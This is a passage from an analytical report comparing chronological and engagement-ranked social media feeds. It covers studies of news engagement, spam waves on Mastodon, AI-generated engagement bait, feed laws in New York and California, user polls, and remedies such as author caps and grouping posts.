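Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) found in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* that people respond more to links to less reliable sites than to links to better ones, even when the same user posts both. They collected nearly 11 million posts with news links, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. They rated each site from 0 to 1 using combined expert scores and compared posts by the same user, so a user's number of followers and usual posting rate can't explain the result.

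Links to the lowest-rated sites got roughly 7 percent more likes and reshares than links to the highest-rated ones. The lowest-rated sites had an advantage on all seven platforms, including those where most users lean left. High-quality sites still got more engagement in total, because people share them far more often.

Mosleh and colleagues trace much of the gap to weak engagement with links to Reuters, *USA Today*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Low-quality sites didn't get unusually high engagement. The result held when the researchers accounted for paywalls.

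Ranking can't be the whole reason either, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts newest first. Readers seem to respond less to the big newspapers even when no algorithm has chosen the posts, so a feed ranked by engagement would tend to show those papers less. On X, the only platform with view counts, lower-quality links also got more views, but the relationship was a fifth as strong as for engagement.

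The 7 percent difference and Reuters' loss of 97 percent of its places in the 2023 audit measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. An outlet's own account mostly links to one site, so it adds almost nothing to a comparison of posts by the same user. The study also doesn't show whether readers dislike a source or find its topics duller, and it doesn't include Facebook.

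### Social engagement compared with web traffic

Another way to judge an outlet's visibility is to compare its performance on social media with what its website traffic would predict. *Are partisan, unreliable, digital-born, and mass-oriented media more likely to thrive* (Yang, Yang and colleagues) did this for 766 American outlets, using 8.4 million posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The data cover February to July 2022, according to Bruns's notes on an earlier talk about the study, *What News Outlets Benefit the Most from Social Media Logics?* (2024).

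On all three platforms, newspapers got less engagement relative to their web traffic than outlets that began online. Partisan outlets got more than non-partisan ones, with no clear difference between left and right. Outlets aimed at a mass audience also got more engagement than their traffic predicted. Outlets with older audiences had an advantage only on Facebook, and those with more female audiences did worse on Twitter.

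Unreliable outlets had a clear advantage only on Twitter. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite found one on Facebook too: unreliable sources drew 14 percent of engagement there but only 2.3 percent of web traffic. Changes Facebook made may explain the difference, since reactions to low-quality outlets there fell by almost half in the spring of 2022, in the middle of the period Yang and colleagues studied.

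The comparison can't separate the effects of ranking from those of outlets' business strategies. Many newspapers charge for access and try to bring readers directly to their sites, while online outlets have relied more on social platforms for readers. A newspaper could therefore have high web traffic but weak social engagement because of its strategy. Engagement also depends on how readily an outlet's audience reacts, and partisan readers tend to be more active on social media.

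### The same words from different accounts

All these studies compare posts with different content, so a difference in reach could reflect the writing or the story. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* avoids this by comparing identical texts that different authors posted within two hours of each other. The researchers recorded the top 50 posts in public Bluesky feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026 and found 64,853 sets of matching posts in 250 feeds. Most were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings, and many came from pairs of accounts that published the same text in parallel.

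In 6.8 percent of the sets, one copy reached the top ten while another didn't appear in the top 50. On average, the better-placed copy got 66 percent of the set's total exposure, measured with more weight on higher positions.

To measure the penalty for authors new to a feed, the researchers scored each post as one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. A newcomer's copy scored 0.061 lower on average, which is about the score of a post in 16th place. Newcomers' copies were also less likely to appear at all, by 27 percentage points among copies posted within 30 minutes of each other. The researchers tested 304 other features, such as images and hashtags, and none had a detectable effect.

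Allowing for the order of posting reduced the penalty only slightly, to 0.049. Order could matter because a feed might drop the later of two identical posts as a duplicate, which would hurt any author who tended to post second. Falling demand and departing users can't explain the penalty either, because the identical posts competed in the same feed at the same moment.

The feeds' own rules could explain it, though. Some feeds may accept posts only from a list of approved accounts, or favour accounts the feed's operator trusts. An author outside the list would look like a newcomer every time, even if past exposure had no effect. The researchers couldn't see most of the feeds' code, or whether moderators had limited some accounts. They also counted an author as new if none of the author's posts had appeared since recording began, so some newcomers may have been regulars the year before.

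## Whether chronological feeds are more exposed to spam

Many defenders of ranking argue that it protects readers from accounts that post too much. Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, made this argument in *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). He mainly criticized engagement ranking, which he thought encouraged sensational and divisive posts, but he also thought chronological feeds were a poor replacement.

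Ovadya argues that people produce more of whatever a feed shows widely, because they can turn attention into money and power. He describes a chronological feed as a simple system that ranks by recency, so it mainly rewards the accounts that post the most. He writes that engagement ranking can limit this by not showing too many posts from the same person. He ends by asking platforms to stop rewarding "engaging sensationalism and chronological spam".

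His own proposal was to favour posts that people on opposite sides of a dispute both respond well to. In a longer report, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), he added that time order works only where people have chosen accounts to follow, so it can't pick the next video on YouTube or fill the feed of a new user who follows nobody.

The protection Ovadya describes comes from limiting repeated authors, which a platform could also do in a chronological feed. Without that limit, a ranked feed would still give an account more space for posting more, as the share formulas show. His argument therefore counts against a chronological feed with no other rules, but it doesn't show that readers need engagement ranking.

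He also offers little evidence about spam. He says that messaging services in Kenya, India and Brazil, which show messages in time order, seem to share many of the problems of engagement-ranked platforms, but he is referring to division. He says that Facebook made things worse in at least some cases when it tried a chronological feed. He doesn't estimate how much repetition readers see or how much they mind it.

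Milli and colleagues cite Ovadya's essay when they call news outlets' frequent posting "spam", so the two works are not independent evidence for that judgement.

### The claim in disputes over feed laws

Mosseri made a similar argument about Instagram when he opposed Australia's proposed rule, saying that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the rule would require platforms to let people set a chronological feed as their default. Anyone who found that feed full of brands could still use the ranked one.

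American laws go further for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in June 2024, restricts feeds based on a child's past likes and engagement. The state announced its detailed rules on 28 July 2026, as Vielkind (2026) reported in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027 and give parents a say in whether a platform can use such feeds. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, has asked a federal judge to block the rules, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). California's law, SB 976, bars platforms from showing personalised feeds to users they know to be minors unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court let most of it take effect in September 2025, according to the California Attorney General. On 5 August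 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to stop the state from enforcing the feed rules against Meta, TikTok and Google. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also follow state regulations on working out which users are minors.

The platforms' case in California is mainly about free speech. Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) groups their arguments under the platforms' own expression, users' right to receive information, the right to distribute protected speech, and YouTube's complaint that part of the law is too vague. The companies also compared personalised feeds to content moderation, which includes removing spam, but this didn't persuade Davila.

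Davila, following an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, treats chronological order as a way of organising posts that expresses no message. Ovadya treats it as a ranking system with winners and losers. Both can be right, because a rule can favour frequent posters without expressing any view about them.

California's law also seems to allow measures against spam. It covers feeds that select or prioritise posts using information associated with the user or the user's device. A limit of two posts per author, applied to everyone, uses no such information, and neither does a filter that removes posts containing known scam links. The law also exempts posts from creators the user has expressly asked for, and requests to block or demote particular material. On this reading, platforms could offer children a feed of followed accounts with a limit on posts per author, a spam filter and a mute button.

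### Do readers mind flooding?

Milli and colleagues' counts show that busy accounts can fill a large part of the chronological feed. The 25 most common accounts filled 5,716 of its roughly 17,300 top-ten places, or a third. In the ranked feeds, the 25 most common accounts filled a quarter of the places, and a third of those posts were Musk's. These totals combine hundreds of readers, so they don't show how often a single reader saw the same account.

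The researchers asked participants whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one in their two feeds.

| Answer | All posts, chronological | All posts, ranked | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Readers rejected almost exactly the same share of posts in both feeds. The ranked feed had slightly more posts that people wanted and slightly fewer that left them indifferent. Repetition that bored readers without annoying them would show up as this kind of difference, but the gain was only about one extra wanted post in every 45.

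Readers rejected 22 percent of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 16 percent of those in the chronological feed. If spam means posts that people don't want to see, the ranked feed contained more political spam than the chronological one.

"Spam" is a poor name for frequent posts from accounts people chose to follow. A reader who follows Reuters has asked for its posts and can stop them at any time, unlike someone who receives an email scam. Reuters may still post more than some followers would like, but they can mute or unfollow it.

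The averages don't show how readers rated the news outlets' posts, but they limit how many of those posts readers are likely to have rejected. The 16 news outlets among the biggest losers held at least 16 percent of the places in the chronological feed, since they lost that share under ranking. If readers had rejected half of those outlets' posts, that would account for about 8 of the 13.4 percentage points of rejected posts in the chronological feed. Readers would then have rejected only about 6 percent of everything else in that feed, less than half the rate in the ranked one. That could happen if they were unusually fond of the other accounts they followed, but they more likely rejected far fewer than half of the outlets' posts.

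The rating method is a bigger problem for testing whether one account floods a feed. Participants judged posts one at a time, in an order that mixed the two feeds. A reader might want each of six Reuters headlines and still dislike seeing six in a row. The survey had no question about whether the feed as a whole had too many posts from one account.

Readers who strongly dislike a frequent poster have also probably unfollowed it already. The ratings come from people who stayed, and they would be worse if everyone who had ever followed a deal account still did. But readers of a chronological feed normally deal with flooding by unfollowing, so the ratings are a fair guide to what they put up with.

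The browser experiment on X comes closer to testing the feed as a whole. Participants used each feed for a week and were about equally satisfied with both, although the chronological feed carried far more news.

### What people say they prefer

In a 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds*. Among the heaviest users, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent preferred chronological ones.

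The overall result doesn't suggest that most people think chronological feeds are full of spam. The result for heavy users could fit the flooding argument, because people who follow many accounts have more posts to get through and more reason to want help choosing. But Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on a YouGov poll, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. Alternatively, enjoying ranked feeds may lead people to use social media more, since ranking has brought people back in company experiments.

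Age may also explain part of the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51 percent of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds and 30 percent preferred chronological ones. Older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57 to 16 percent. The under-30s' preference for algorithmic feeds had risen quickly, from 38 percent in March 2023.

The wording of a poll can change how large the preference for chronological feeds looks. When YouGov asked about each arrangement separately, 76 percent said showing posts chronologically was a good idea and 48 percent said the same of ordering them by algorithm, so at least 24 percent approved of both. None of these questions mentioned spam, and what people tell a pollster can differ from what they do. Before the 2023 experiment on X, 76 percent of participants were using the ranked feed.

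### Unsolicited posts

Scams, fake giveaways and other spam have fewer ways into a feed limited to accounts the reader follows. A spammer has to persuade the reader to follow them, take over an account the reader already follows, or get one of those accounts to repost the spam. If the feed also includes posts from strangers, spam can also reach the reader if the ranking system scores it highly enough.

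The difference is smaller in practice than this suggests, because reposts bring strangers' posts into chronological feeds too. In the February 2023 recordings, strangers wrote 31 percent of the posts in chronological feeds and 43 percent in ranked feeds. The need for a repost gives some protection, since people don't often repost obvious scams, but they do repost convincing ones.

Ranked feeds on other platforms also rely on content from strangers. IPPR, a British think tank, found that social media showed people in Britain twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. It attributes this to designs that favour whatever holds attention. Some of those strangers are influencers that users chose to follow, so the figure overstates how much of the content was unsolicited.

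Chronological feeds are vulnerable to stolen accounts. If a scammer takes over one friend's account in the worked example and posts 50 links in a day, those links make up 50 of the day's 248 posts, or about two of the reader's top ten. A ranked feed with an author-diversity rule would show fewer, and its model might rank the links lower because nobody was responding to them. But in the chronological feed, the links reach only the friend's followers and the people those followers repost them to, and each reader can stop them by unfollowing or muting one account.

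In a ranked feed, one successful scam post can reach far more people than in a chronological one. Blocking its author doesn't help much if the next scam comes from a different stranger. X evidently sees strangers as the greater risk, because the August 2026 code applies 26 moderation checks to posts only when the reader doesn't follow the author.

Ranked feeds have an advantage against bad sources that people follow, because a platform can demote their posts. In a strictly chronological feed, it can remove those posts but not demote them. This may partly explain why users saw more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds in Meta's 2020 experiment.

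### Spam waves on Mastodon

Mastodon is a useful test because its home feed shows posts and reposts from followed accounts newest first, rather than ranking them by engagement. It is a network of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow one another.

In May 2023, automated accounts on mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server, sent large numbers of private messages promoting cryptocurrency schemes. Some other servers responded by limiting or cutting off contact with mastodon.social, which also affected its ordinary users.

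A larger wave followed in February 2024. Attackers automatically created accounts on small servers that let anyone register, including some that their operators had more or less abandoned. They used the accounts to post messages mentioning users on other servers. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, told TechCrunch that earlier attacks had focused on large servers such as mastodon.social, where the project's own team could respond. This time, administrators across the network had to find and block the unattended servers one by one.

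Both spam waves reached people mainly through messages and mentions, which appear as notifications even when the user does not follow the sender. Ranking the home feed would not have kept this spam out. The weak points were open registration, absent moderators and any account's ability to mention any other.

Mastodon's developers responded by changing registration and notifications, while keeping the home feed in time order. An update released during the 2024 wave switched servers from open registration to moderator approval if no moderator had logged in for a week. A later version let users filter notifications from people they don't follow, new accounts and strangers who send private mentions.

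Mastodon's public feeds were more exposed to spam. Each server also offers a feed of every public post it knows about, newest first, whether or not the reader follows the author. An account that sends 1,000 of the next 2,000 posts fills half of this feed, even if it has no followers. The same applies to hashtag pages in time order. Chronological feeds are much easier to exploit when anyone can add a post than when readers choose which authors they see.

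Mastodon is an imperfect comparison for larger networks. It has far fewer users than X or Facebook and doesn't pay people for views, so professional spammers have less reason to target it. Its home feeds might contain more spam if it were ten times the size.

### Engagement bait and mass-produced posts

AI has made engagement bait cheap to produce. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The posts drew hundreds of millions of reactions, comments and shares. Some pages sent people to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist. Facebook also showed the images to people who didn't follow the pages.

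An operator who runs 50 pages, each posting 20 AI images a day, publishes 1,000 images a day. If one image in 10,000 goes viral, that will happen about every ten days on average. An author-diversity rule would barely affect this, because each reader sees only one or two posts from each page. In a chronological feed of followed accounts, the images would reach nobody until the pages gained followers.

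Later evidence suggests the problem has spread. In November 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were mass-produced AI content. The account had no history, so this shows what YouTube recommends by default, not what an established viewer sees. Meta said in July 2025 that it had acted against about 500,000 Facebook accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement in the first half of that year. That figure depends on how hard Meta looked for spam as well as how much there was.

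Several cryptocurrency services gave X users points, which could later be worth money, for posts and replies about particular projects. In January 2026 Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X would no longer give such services access to its programming interface, because they had led to a lot of AI-written posts and reply spam. X itself also pays some authors according to the engagement their posts attract. X's older ranking code weighted predicted replies far above likes, so a post with many paid replies could look unusually engaging.

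A chronological home feed would remove part of the reward for reply spam, because replies wouldn't move a post up. Someone who opens a friend's post from the Following tab would still see spam replies underneath, unless X filters them.

This evidence doesn't prove that ranking caused the flood of AI posts, because Facebook, YouTube and X also have the largest audiences and, in many cases, pay authors directly. Ranking systems can also demote bait if a platform looks for it. Facebook has done so for years, and Bier said that X had sharply cut its recommendations of ragebait. But platforms that rank by engagement have to keep finding new kinds of bait, because bait attracts the engagement that mainly determines ranking.

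AI also makes it easier to flood chronological feeds. If the outlet in the worked example used AI to publish 1,000 posts a day, it would fill 91 percent of the reader's feed. Most readers would presumably unfollow it, which limits how far an account can take this approach.

### Remedies that keep time order

Platforms can reduce flooding without predicting what readers will engage with. The table shows the effect of several remedies on the worked example, in which the outlet posts 100 times a day and the 50 friends together post another 100.

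| Remedy | Outlet's share of the first ten places | If it posts 200 times a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| Group consecutive posts by one author | 33% | 40% |
| Show at most two posts per author in each ten | 20% | 20% |
| Limit every account to 24 posts a day | 19% | 19% |
| Mute the outlet or move it to a separate list | 0% | 0% |

**Grouping** folds neighbouring posts by the same author into one item that the reader can open. If the outlet writes a fraction $p$ of the posts, and the friends' posts rarely fall next to others by the same friend, its share of items is about

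$$\frac{p}{1+p}$$

This can never exceed one half, however much the outlet posts. Grouping doesn't remove any posts, so someone who wants all the headlines can still open the group. Grouping works less well when several outlets post at once, because their posts interrupt one another and form fewer groups.

A cap per author, such as two posts in every ten, sets a firmer limit. The number is arbitrary, but the outlet's share of the feed stops growing once it reaches the cap. However, the feed may leave out something important. If a newspaper publishes ten updates on an earthquake, the reader sees only the latest two and has to visit the newspaper's profile for the rest. The cap also makes the feed slightly less chronological, since a friend's older post can appear ahead of the outlet's newer one.

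**Posting limits** apply to every reader, including those who want all of an outlet's posts, and they have to be low to affect flooding. Twitter long allowed each account 2,400 posts a day, which would stop a runaway bot but not a newspaper. A limit of 24 would cut the outlet's share to 19 percent, but it would also be too low for a wire service. Limits work better against forwarding. In April 2020 WhatsApp, whose chats are in time order, limited the forwarding of frequently forwarded messages to one chat at a time. It then reported a 70 percent fall in such messages.

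Readers can choose what they see by muting accounts or putting them in lists. They can mute an outlet to hide its posts without unfollowing it. A list gives frequent posters their own feed, and Mastodon lets users hide a list's members from the home feed, so someone could put ten newspapers in one list and keep the home feed for friends. Bluesky users can also add a feed called Quiet Posters, which shows posts from the less active accounts they follow.

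Ovadya argues that letting people choose their own ranking would help them manage what they see but would do little to change what journalists and politicians produce. The same is true of muting. If 5 percent of followers mute an outlet that posts 100 times a day, it keeps 95 percent of its audience and has little reason to post less. A cap or grouping that applies to everyone by default, however, changes how much visibility the outlet gains from an extra post in every follower's feed.

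An operator can get around a cap on posts per account by splitting its posts among many accounts. In a feed limited to followed accounts, each new account has to persuade readers to follow it before they see its posts. In a feed that adds strangers, 50 accounts with two posts each can reach readers from the first day while staying under the cap, and the platform has to detect that one operator runs them.
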